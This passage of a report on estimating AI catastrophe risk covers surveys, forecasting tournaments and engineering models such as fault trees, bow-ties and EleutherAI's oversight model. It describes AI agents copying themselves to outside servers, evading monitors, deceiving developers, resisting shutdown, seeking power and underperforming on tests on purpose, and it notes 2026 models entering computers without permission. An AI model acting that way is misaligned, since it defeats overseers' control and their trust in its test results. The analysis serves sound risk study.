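Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to suppose that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among the possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The average share for extremely bad outcomes, "e.g. human extinction", was 9%. It's odd that this is lower than 16.2%, because assuming that such machines exist should, if anything, make a catastrophe more likely. Respondents may give bad outcomes a smaller share when they also have to assign shares to good ones.

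Forecasts of AI progress were just as sensitive to how the question was asked. The survey's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The dates also depended on whether respondents were asked for the year matching a given probability or the probability by a given year.

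In the most extreme example, cited by Grace and colleagues, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of the odds of rare events. Someone who thinks a disaster is extremely unlikely may write 1% when answering in percentages, because it feels like the bottom of the scale. After seeing that a familiar accident has odds of one in several million, the same person may realise that 1% is a large number.

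The format probably affects AI researchers less, because they are used to working with probabilities and many have thought about the subject before. Grace and colleagues add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, which suggests that further examples wouldn't radically lower their answers. But nobody has shown how large the effect would be among researchers.

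Surveys can also ask experts for a verbal rating instead of a number. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% chose "very plausible", 33.3% "somewhat plausible" and 7.8% "not at all plausible". Verbal ratings avoid false precision, but they can hide large differences between people who chose the same words.

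### Who chooses to answer

About 85% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted didn't respond. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey. If those who didn't respond would have given an average of 2%, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 4% instead of 16.2%.

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by describing the survey only vaguely in the invitation and paying people to respond. They also looked for signs that respondents differed from nonrespondents, and found none that would change the results much. These steps make a large bias less likely but can't rule it out, because nobody knows how the nonrespondents would have answered.

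*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to build a career in it. This optimism could raise researchers' risk estimates by making powerful systems seem closer, or lower them by making the problems seem easy to solve.

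Selection is much more obvious when people choose to attend an event about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from an audience at Harvard University to a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers' mean. The audience also answered more than two years after the researchers, chose from ranges instead of writing a number, and saw a version of the question that added the word "unimpeded", so selection probably accounts for only part of the difference.

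### Estimates from inside the laboratories

In September 2026, several people who work on AI publicly gave figures. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, saying the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, responded that the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade was above 10%. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports his estimate correctly, but the summary at the top changes "the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

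Others soon followed, in interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published. Smartmania reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half and compared it to tossing a coin. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance didn't seem unreasonable to him, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

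All of these figures are for extinction. Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, spoke directly about loss of control. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" that control would fail catastrophically and irreversibly in the very near term. His statement is closer to the event these estimates are supposed to measure, but it includes no number, so we can't tell whether he was more or less worried than Hubinger.

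Laboratory staff may know things that outsiders don't, including how unreleased systems behave, but we hear from only some of them. Palisade acknowledged that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed to be interviewed mostly had something to say, and that safety teams were overrepresented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12. People often join safety teams because they already think the risk is high, so their agreement is weak evidence that other staff at their laboratories would agree.

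The interests of people who work at AI companies could bias them in either direction. Some critics suspect that companies talk about danger to attract regulation that would hold back smaller competitors. But an employee with valuable shares has an obvious reason to play the danger down. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a more basic objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She argues that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning evidence could show them to be wrong. If humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger can fairly reply that he thought survival was more likely. His figure would be easier to assess if he also said what signs of real danger he expected to see in, say, 2028, and how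 much he would lower his estimate if they didn't appear.

### Sharing reasons anonymously

Surveys and interviews collect opinions that people may have formed in a few seconds. A Delphi study gives participants time to reconsider. They answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop them from deferring to the most famous person in the group.

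*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study from MIT and the University of Queensland, used this method with 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and experts rated only those in their own areas. For each risk, they divided a 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments took no further precautions against AI risks, and again assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

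Assuming no further precautions, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of catastrophe of at least 10%. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception, cyberattacks and self-replication. For misalignment, the average was about 17% without further precautions and 9% with them. This suggests the experts thought precautions could nearly halve this risk, though each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be.

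These figures are higher than the 5% from AI researchers and cover only five years, but they are for a far less severe event. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion in damage, according to the figures Carlsmith used. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave a probability of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe that kills at least 800 million people by 2030. Those tournaments also had different participants, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the definition of catastrophe.

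Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 risks separately, and didn't ask for the overall probability that at least one of the catastrophes happens. NDTV reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI, but 10% was roughly the minimum for each of 18 separate risks. The overall probability can't be lower than the highest single figure, 21.5%. If 18 of the risks were independent and exactly 10% likely, the chance of at least one of those 18 happening would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

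Saeri and colleagues describe their averages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and people who specialise in a risk may be unusually worried about it. Sharing reasons didn't lead the experts to agree on the worst outcomes. They disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, and misalignment was among the risks that divided them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work on the question together, might succeed where the Delphi method didn't.

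### Bringing the two sides together

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in particular risks. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuading others. The AI specialists' final median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 3%, and the superforecasters' was about 0.4%, a gap that months of discussion had hardly narrowed.

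In 2023 FRI chose 22 people from opposite ends of this disagreement and asked them to find out why it persisted. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group, who were all specialists, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Neither group moved much towards the other's estimate.

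The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The participants had spent weeks reading and discussing the other side's arguments, so ignorance of them can't explain this. They also had broadly similar expectations about AI in the near term. Their main differences were about what would happen after 2030, and about how much evidence people should require before taking the risk of an unprecedented disaster seriously. Events before 2030 are unlikely to settle the disagreement about evidence. The sceptics thought that anyone predicting such a disaster had to justify each step, while the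 concerned group thought that building something more capable than humans was dangerous unless someone could show otherwise.

The two sides were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being at some point in the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. So the sceptics were not confident that AI would turn out well. They mainly doubted that it would cause a particular kind of catastrophe this century.

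### What a good record can show

FRI has since checked some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the AI specialists. For example, the superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists gave about 9%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached it in July 2025. But across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

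The researchers in the AI Impacts survey may have made a similar mistake. In 2023 they estimated a 50% chance that AI could prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals within 22 years. Klainerman notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts from one of its systems in October 2026. If some of the manuscripts meet that standard, AI reached the milestone about 19 years before 2045, the year the survey's estimate implied.

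These misses should raise some people's estimates of the risk, but perhaps not by much. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions in 2023 already thought it 80% likely that the dangerous kind of system would be feasible by 2070. Raising that 80% to 100% would by itself increase their overall estimate only from 1% to 1.25%. Their estimate was low mainly because they expected people to stay in control of such systems. Faster progress would matter more if it also left people less time to prepare.

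Superforecasters earned their reputation through calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. To check it, an analyst collects a forecaster's 10% predictions and sees whether about one in ten came true. Most of these predictions are about events within the next year or two, such as elections, price changes and wars. Forecasters can look up how often such events have happened before, and they soon find out when they are wrong. They can't do either for the first loss of control of a highly capable AI system.

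Waiting for the outcome wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two groups either. A forecaster who put extinction by 2100 at 3% gave survival a 97% chance, and one who put extinction at 0.4% gave survival a 99.6% chance, so survival would favour the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. Telling them apart reliably would take something like 100 separate civilisations in the same position. The chance that AI would destroy at least one of them is 95% if the 3% forecast is right, and 33% if the 0.4% forecast is right.

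A good record on ordinary questions can also hide large errors about rare events. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. For events that happen 3% of the time, a forecaster who always says 3% can expect a score of 0.0291, and one who always says 0.4% can expect 0.0298. The second forecaster underestimates the probability by a factor of more than seven, but anyone comparing the scores would need a very large number of questions to notice.

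A strong forecasting record still counts for something, because it suggests that a person checks how often similar things have happened and changes their mind when the evidence changes. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did, and acknowledge that their own experts may be less well calibrated. But checking past cases helps only if some of them are similar. New technologies have never wiped out humanity, which is reassuring if advanced AI is like earlier inventions. The better comparison might be the arrival of a more intelligent species, which has gone badly for many other animals. A forecaster has to choose between these comparisons, and skill at predicting events such as elections helps little with that choice.

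Experts can disagree widely even about forecasts that can eventually be checked. In a 2025 FRI survey, a quarter of the experts thought it at least 81% likely that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter thought it at most 30% likely. At least one of these groups must be badly calibrated on this question, and people will eventually find out which, but nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in the same way.

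### Asking the language models

In November 2026, Kauk put the main question from the AI Impacts survey to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at every available reasoning setting. At default settings, the models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The surveyed researchers' answers varied five times as much.

The 241 opinions are not independent, because developers train these models on much of the same text, including the published surveys, and often use similar methods to shape how the models respond. Kauk found that 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If a model answers "about 10%" because it learned that figure from articles about the AI Impacts survey, its answer adds no evidence beyond the survey itself.

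A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large group. If *n* estimates are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the errors of 241 models have a correlation of 0.1, the models provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that number falls to about 2. We can't infer the correlation from the models' close agreement, because they would agree just as closely if they had all learned the same wrong figure.

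The formula applies to people too. AI researchers read the same papers and news reports, and participants in a Delphi study see each other's answers before giving their final ones. Answers from 1,321 researchers therefore provide less information than 1,321 independent opinions would, though the researchers' wide disagreement suggests that they aren't all repeating the same number.

Kauk found that the typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. More capable models might be better at assessing the danger, or they might have retained more of what people have written about it. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, and letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate.

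The models chose loss of control as the most likely cause of a catastrophe in 88% of their answers. They had to pick from four options, and the other three were malicious use, competitive pressure and failures within organisations. The list described loss of control as the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. So much human writing about extinction from AI concerns this difficulty that we would expect the same answer from models repeating their training data. Kauk suggests training a model without the published estimates and seeing whether it still arrives at 10%.

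## Calculating risk with engineering models

Survey respondents usually estimate the probability of a whole catastrophe at once. Engineers who assess a reactor or an aircraft instead estimate how often smaller events happen, such as a valve sticking, and combine these estimates in a model of how the system could fail. Researchers have started to do the same for AI, mostly for cyberattacks, using a few standard diagrams.

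### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, which engineers call the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a company wants to know the chance that, within a year, one of its AI agents copies itself to an outside server and the copy starts running there. An analyst decides that three things would have to happen. The percentages are invented, and the later ones assume that the agent makes an attempt:

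- The agent tries to copy itself (10%).
- It finds a way out, through either a stolen password (20%) or a software flaw (10%).
- Staff don't stop it in time, because either the monitor misses the attempt (5%) or the shutdown order takes too long (10%).

Where any one of several causes is enough, the analyst joins them with an OR gate. The chance that neither way out works is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, so the chance that at least one works is 28%. The same calculation gives a 14.5% chance that staff don't stop the agent in time. Where every condition is necessary, the analyst uses an AND gate, which multiplies the probabilities:

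0.10 × 0.28 × 0.145 = 0.41%

The chance of the top event is therefore about one in 250.

The tree also helps the company choose between repairs. Halving the chance of a slow shutdown would lower the total to 0.27%, while removing every software flaw would lower it to 0.29%. Few people would guess from the list of causes that the first repair is slightly better.

An event tree works in the other direction, starting with something that has gone wrong and following what could happen next. It splits at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. Suppose the agent has made its attempt and that, if a copy starts running outside, the company has an 80% chance of shutting it down within a week.

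| What follows the attempt | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent finds no way out | 72% |
| It finds a way out, but staff stop it in time | 23.9% |
| The copy runs outside for less than a week | 3.2% |
| The copy is still running after a week | 0.8% |

The first two outcomes are near misses, the third is a serious incident and the last could be much worse. An event tree keeps them separate, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended, instead of reducing them to one average.

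A bow-tie diagram joins the two trees at the top event, with the fault tree on the left and the event tree on the right. Analysts mark safeguards as barriers on the lines, so the diagram shows which ones prevent the event and which limit the damage afterwards.

Carlucci and colleagues decided against using any of the three diagrams for loss of control. They argue that these methods trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. In the example, if staff relax the company's access rules a little every month, no new event appears in the tree, but several of its probabilities rise together.

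### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent a shared influence like this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company's tests have badly underestimated the agent. If they have, it has a 91% chance of finding a way out and a 73% chance of not being stopped in time. If they haven't, the chances are 21% and 8%.

These figures still average 28% and 14.5%, the same as in the fault tree. But the two failures now tend to happen together, which doubles the chance of the top event to 0.82%. An analyst can also reason backwards through the network. If the agent has found a way out, the chance that the tests underestimated it rises from 10% to about 33%.

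But networks need many more inputs than trees. An event with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, adds that it is hard to get well-calibrated probabilities from specialists even for smaller networks. Analysts therefore leave out many connections they suspect are real.

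### The SaferAI method

The research organisation SaferAI has developed the most detailed method for applying these tools to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six steps and illustrates them with cyberattacks by people using language models.

Analysts first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, which gives 560 combinations for cyberattacks, and keeping a small set that is realistic and reasonably representative. They then model each scenario using four quantities: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They break down the chance of success into the chances of smaller steps, much as in a fault tree.

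The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. Analysts rely on incident reports and past cases, and ask specialists to check the figures. Murray and colleagues tested one of these specialists by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and someone who notices planted errors may still miss subtler ones.

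In the fourth step, analysts choose indicators of what an AI system can do, usually benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In the fifth step, they connect these indicators to the risk. They show experts a benchmark task and ask them to imagine that it is the hardest one a language model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with access to that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They can revise their answers after discussing them with the group.

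They repeat this for about five levels of ability, so a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using language models in place of the experts. The language models' estimates closely followed the trend and reasoning of only one of the two human groups.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The software picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert gave, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. An analyst might then report 90% confidence that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. Because each run uses only one expert's values, it preserves that expert's optimism or pessimism, which the interactive version of Carlsmith's argument may not have done.

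Another invented example shows why the four quantities need separate estimates. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 20%, attempts per group by 60%, the success rate by 50% and the damage per success by 20%, the expected damage more than triples, to about $35 million a year, even though none of the four quantities doubles.

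### What the method found about cyberattacks

SaferAI applied the method to cyberattacks in a companion paper. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary, AI increased the estimated risk across the types of attack studied. In some scenarios it made attackers more capable, while in others it let them attack more often or allowed less skilled people to take part. These differences matter for defence because a measure that stops beginners may do little against experts who work faster.

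The results are estimates of what AI would do, and there is still little evidence that they are accurate. Murray and colleagues compared the answers their simulated experts gave when using two similar benchmarks and found them within 3.6 percentage points of each other, but they acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. One of their models of moderately skilled attackers may provide a better test. It predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI systems can complete nearly all the tasks in the BountyBench benchmark, which should be large enough for security companies to notice.

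The method could underestimate the total risk because it covers only the chosen scenarios rather than all cyberattacks. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage and may miss rare, enormous losses. Murray and colleagues also set the "leak" to zero. Analysts can add this term to an OR gate to account for causes they haven't thought of, and it serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's category for unknown scenarios.

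### Does the method transfer to loss of control?

Carlucci and colleagues think the method doesn't work for loss of control because there are no agreed steps, catastrophic precedents or mature propensity tests. Analysts of cyberattacks, by contrast, can use a public catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, that divides attacks into standard steps, and they can estimate probabilities from decades of records.

Murray and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that loss of control has no baseline in the usual sense, since it can't happen without AI, but they believe their method applies because loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. Researchers disagree even within SaferAI. Jakub Kryś, who works there and helped write the companion paper on cyberattacks, is one of the authors who think the method breaks down.

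The lack of a catastrophic precedent is probably the least serious of the three problems. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, estimated the risk of a core meltdown in large American power reactors of a type that had never melted down. Jackson and colleagues explain that it did this by dividing the disaster into smaller events that people could observe. Similarly, a company can record how often its monitor misses a planted attack or how long a shutdown takes, even if no agent has ever escaped.

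The lack of an agreed set of steps is harder to dismiss. Analysts can choose a published pathway, but others may choose a different one. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk, and warn that results from different structures would be hard to compare. They add that classical methods assume people can identify most kinds of failure in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a pump, which has a single function, but much less so for an AI system that can attempt almost anything a person can do on a computer.

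The most serious problem is estimating propensity, or how often AI agents would try to escape a company's control. In a model of loss of control, these agents take the place of the attackers. The company can count its agents, but their propensity is harder to measure. With cybercrime, analysts know that criminals want money and can see how often they attack. A benchmark of coding skill provides almost no evidence about whether an AI agent wants to escape, and an agent that hides its intentions could also spoil a more direct test. Murray and colleagues expect that the possibility of tests missing a system's capabilities, including through deliberate underperformance, would outweigh every other input to their models.

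At best, the method would cover only some ways of losing control. Murray and colleagues do not claim that it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. This limit seems to exclude the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

There is still a case for using numbers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenarios without estimates can't help people weigh a risk against the cost of reducing it. When researchers make estimates without scenarios, they tend to measure whatever is easiest, such as benchmark scores, whether or not it matters most. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and none appears, the modelers have to explain why, whereas a prediction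 of "significant" damage can be compatible with almost any result.

That last argument is only partly convincing for loss of control, since nobody can check the probability of a unique catastrophe. But it does apply to the earlier steps. For example, an analyst who predicts that agents will try to bypass a monitor 20 times in every million tasks can soon check that prediction.

Some researchers look for a compromise. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) trace pathways from an AI system's characteristics to harm but put the likelihoods in wide bands instead of using precise probabilities. Touzet and colleagues don't want safety to depend on probabilities alone. All five industries they reviewed, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with fixed guarantees, such as requiring a reactor to stay safe if any single component fails. Comparable guarantees are difficult for AI because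 developers don't fully understand how their systems work, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into systems that can be proven safe.

The contrast with cyberattacks may also weaken. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find, which will leave analysts without a reliable baseline for cyberattacks too.

### A bow-tie built from borrowed estimates

A preprint of June 2026 applies a bow-tie to loss of control, covering the period up to 2070. It has six threats, such as AI systems that deceive their developers, resist shutdown or seek power. Each threat starts with a probability between 10% and 20% and has to get past two or three barriers, which fail between 40% and 65% of the time. For deceptive systems, the calculation is:

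0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

Adding the results for all six threats gives 12.4%. The preprint also gives a range for each input, and a Monte Carlo simulation with 1,000 runs produced a similar median of 12.8%. Adding the results assumes that the threats hardly overlap, although one AI system could easily deceive its developers, seek power and resist shutdown.

The inputs come largely from existing opinions about AI risk, which often concern something other than the quantity being estimated. For example, the 45% chance that alignment techniques fail rests partly on Carlsmith's 40% for his premise that safe systems would be much harder to build. The 18% for power-seeking rests partly on the 5% median for human extinction in the AI Impacts survey. The surveyed researchers had presumably already allowed for safeguards, but the model multiplies the 18% by the failure rates of three more safeguards.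 For many other inputs, the preprint acknowledges that the number is an inference and does not appear in its sources.

The preprint presents its result as consistent with expert surveys. This agreement is very weak evidence for the result, because some of the inputs came from the surveys.

The uncertainty is also much larger than the preprint suggests. It reports that 90% of the simulated results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%. That range is narrow because the software drew each input separately, so high values for some inputs tended to cancel out low values for others. The preprint also reports that varying the starting probabilities of all six threats together gave results from 8.2% to 17.9%. The result is about 4% with every input at its lowest value and about 30% with every input at its highest. Experts who are too optimistic about one safeguard may well be too optimistic about the rest,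 so these wider ranges deserve more attention.

The right-hand side of the bow-tie contains a more basic error. The preprint's formula multiplies every consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control, but the preprint reports the result, 1.85 out of 10, as the expected severity if humans do lose control, and concludes that safeguards would usually limit the damage. Without that multiplication, the inputs add up to about 14 on a ten-point scale, so the figure is not evidence that losing control would be mild.

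These faults are fairly easy to find because the preprint lists its inputs and formulas. An expert who gave only a final estimate of "about 13%" could have made the same mistakes without anyone noticing.

### EleutherAI's model of oversight

The bow-tie model assumes that the reliability of safeguards stays constant until 2070. But developers increasingly use AI systems to build and monitor new ones, so a failure of oversight in one generation could weaken oversight of the next. Standard Bayesian networks can't represent this feedback loop directly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built a model designed to do so.

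The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into cooperative and uncooperative parts. Labour is uncooperative if a thorough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and if it tends to produce more of the same in future systems. It makes up 5% of AI labour at the start. More of it appears by accident and through reproduction, but developers fix some of the problems:

new uncooperative labour = (1 − share fixed) × (accidents + reproduction)

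In EleutherAI's central version, about 6% of the effort by people and cooperative AI systems accidentally produces uncooperative labour, and fixes initially remove about 28% of the uncooperative labour that would otherwise appear. While people do most of the development, about 5% of new labour is uncooperative, so the uncooperative share stays steady. If people did almost none of it, the same figures would give about 8%, because existing uncooperative systems would have more influence on development, and the share would start to rise. Uncooperative systems also get better at avoiding detection, and their share eventually settles at about 25%.

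EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary. The 25% is a share of labour, and the model doesn't convert it into a probability of losing control. EleutherAI also warns that the model works best when cooperative labour far exceeds uncooperative labour, so it becomes less reliable as the risk rises.

The central result depends heavily on a few uncertain assumptions.

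| Change to the central version | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| AI systems cause about half as many accidents | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces about 30% less effectively | Just under 10% |
| Developers do three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known problems six times faster | Just under 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |

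The most important assumption, in the last row, is that all misbehaviour can reproduce itself. EleutherAI says this is not true today but expects it to become more true. Anyone who doubts that prediction has little reason to accept the 25% figure. But slightly more pessimistic assumptions lead to a complete takeover by uncooperative systems in the model.

EleutherAI also ran the model with many combinations of assumptions, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of them. That 35% depends on which combinations EleutherAI chose to include, and it deliberately gave 18% of them a much higher accident rate, so the figure isn't the probability that the world stays safe. When EleutherAI also let conditions vary over time, the proportion of combinations that stayed below 10% fell to between 20% and 29%.

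Other conclusions are more robust. The starting share of uncooperative labour and the carelessness of human developers make no lasting difference in the central version, because the long-run outcome depends on what AI systems do once they do most of the work. Observed misbehaviour also tends to rise with actual misbehaviour. Among runs with no more observed misbehaviour than today when AI labour had grown to match human labour, 60% ended below the 10% line, compared with 29% of runs with more. But for every good run there was a bad one with almost the same observed record, so a low observed rate could not prove that AI development was on a safe path.

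EleutherAI is more confident in its advice that companies and governments should be ready to react quickly to such warnings than in its suggestion to roughly triple investment in safety. But even the advice about warnings depends on the model's structure. In the model, misbehaviour becomes visible partly because uncooperative systems need time to learn to evade monitors. If a new system could evade them from the start, there might be no warning.

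### Lessons from the Reactor Safety Study

Trying different inputs can't reveal every mistake in a model's structure. Doubt about the structure is called model uncertainty, and nuclear engineers confronted it soon after the release of the Reactor Safety Study, which put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it couldn't tell whether this estimate was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The group was concerned about poor data and about how the study handled single causes that could disable several safeguards at once.

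The reviewers nevertheless supported fault trees and event trees, and wanted regulators to use them to decide which problems to prioritize. The study had drawn attention to small leaks and human error while regulators were concentrating on the sudden break of a very large pipe. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Coolant escaped, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted.

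A model can rank weaknesses well even if its overall probability is badly wrong. In the fault tree for the escaping agent, the least certain input is the 10% chance that the agent tries to escape. Changing this input to 1% lowers the overall probability to 0.04%, and changing it to 50% raises the overall probability to 2%. In both cases, halving the chance of a slow shutdown still reduces the risk by about a third, slightly more than removing every software flaw would.

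The ranking is less reliable if a whole branch is missing. Suppose the agent is most likely to escape by persuading an employee to copy it. The tree leaves this out, so a company that followed the ranking could spend its money on passwords and software and ignore the largest risk.

### Correcting for a flawed model

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg proposed a way to allow for such mistakes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that a calculated probability applies only if the calculation is sound. The overall risk also has to include the chance that it isn't:

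risk = P(model right) × risk if right + P(model wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose a company calculates that the risk of a catastrophic loss of control is one in a million. There is a 1% chance that its model is seriously wrong, and if so, the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then:

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101

This is about one in 10,000, or 100 times the company's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a billion would barely change the overall estimate, but asking independent analysts to look for missing pathways could change it a lot.

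Correcting for model error matters less when the calculated risk is already high. If the June 2026 preprint, which calculates a 12.8% risk, has a 20% chance of being seriously wrong, and the risk in that case is between 1% and 40%, the corrected estimate is between about 10% and 18%. Model error can also make the calculated risk too high, for example if the preprint counted the same threat several times.

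Both extra numbers are subjective, and analysts have little evidence for either. The risk if the model is wrong is especially hard to estimate, because the estimate can't depend on the model. Analysts may have to fall back on the broad expert opinions that engineering models are supposed to improve on. But leaving out the correction means assuming that the model is certainly right, which is much harder to defend.

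The formula also shows how much confidence in the model a very low estimate requires. If a company calculates a risk of one in a million, the true risk might still be 1% if its model is seriously flawed. The company can then claim an overall risk of two in a million only if the chance of such a flaw is no more than one in 10,000. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a model of AI systems that don't exist yet.

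## Updating an estimate from tests and incidents

An estimate of the risk of losing control of AI should change as people learn more. Developers test each new model, and in 2026 some models broke into computers they had no permission to enter. Nobody has seen a catastrophic loss of control, so analysts have to judge the risk of one from these tests and smaller incidents.

### When nothing has happened yet

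A series of trials without a disaster limits how likely a disaster can be. Suppose the chance of disaster, *p*, is the same in every trial and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials safely is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a disaster | 95% upper bound |
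|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Ten safe trials are compatible with any risk from zero up to the bound of 26%, so a best guess also requires a prior, which describes what someone believed before the trials. If they thought every level of risk from 0% to 100% equally likely, they should put the chance of disaster on the eleventh trial at one in 12. A common alternative, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, gives more weight to values near 0% and 100% and leads to an estimate of one in 22. More safe trials lower both estimates, but the first stays about twice the second no matter how many are run.

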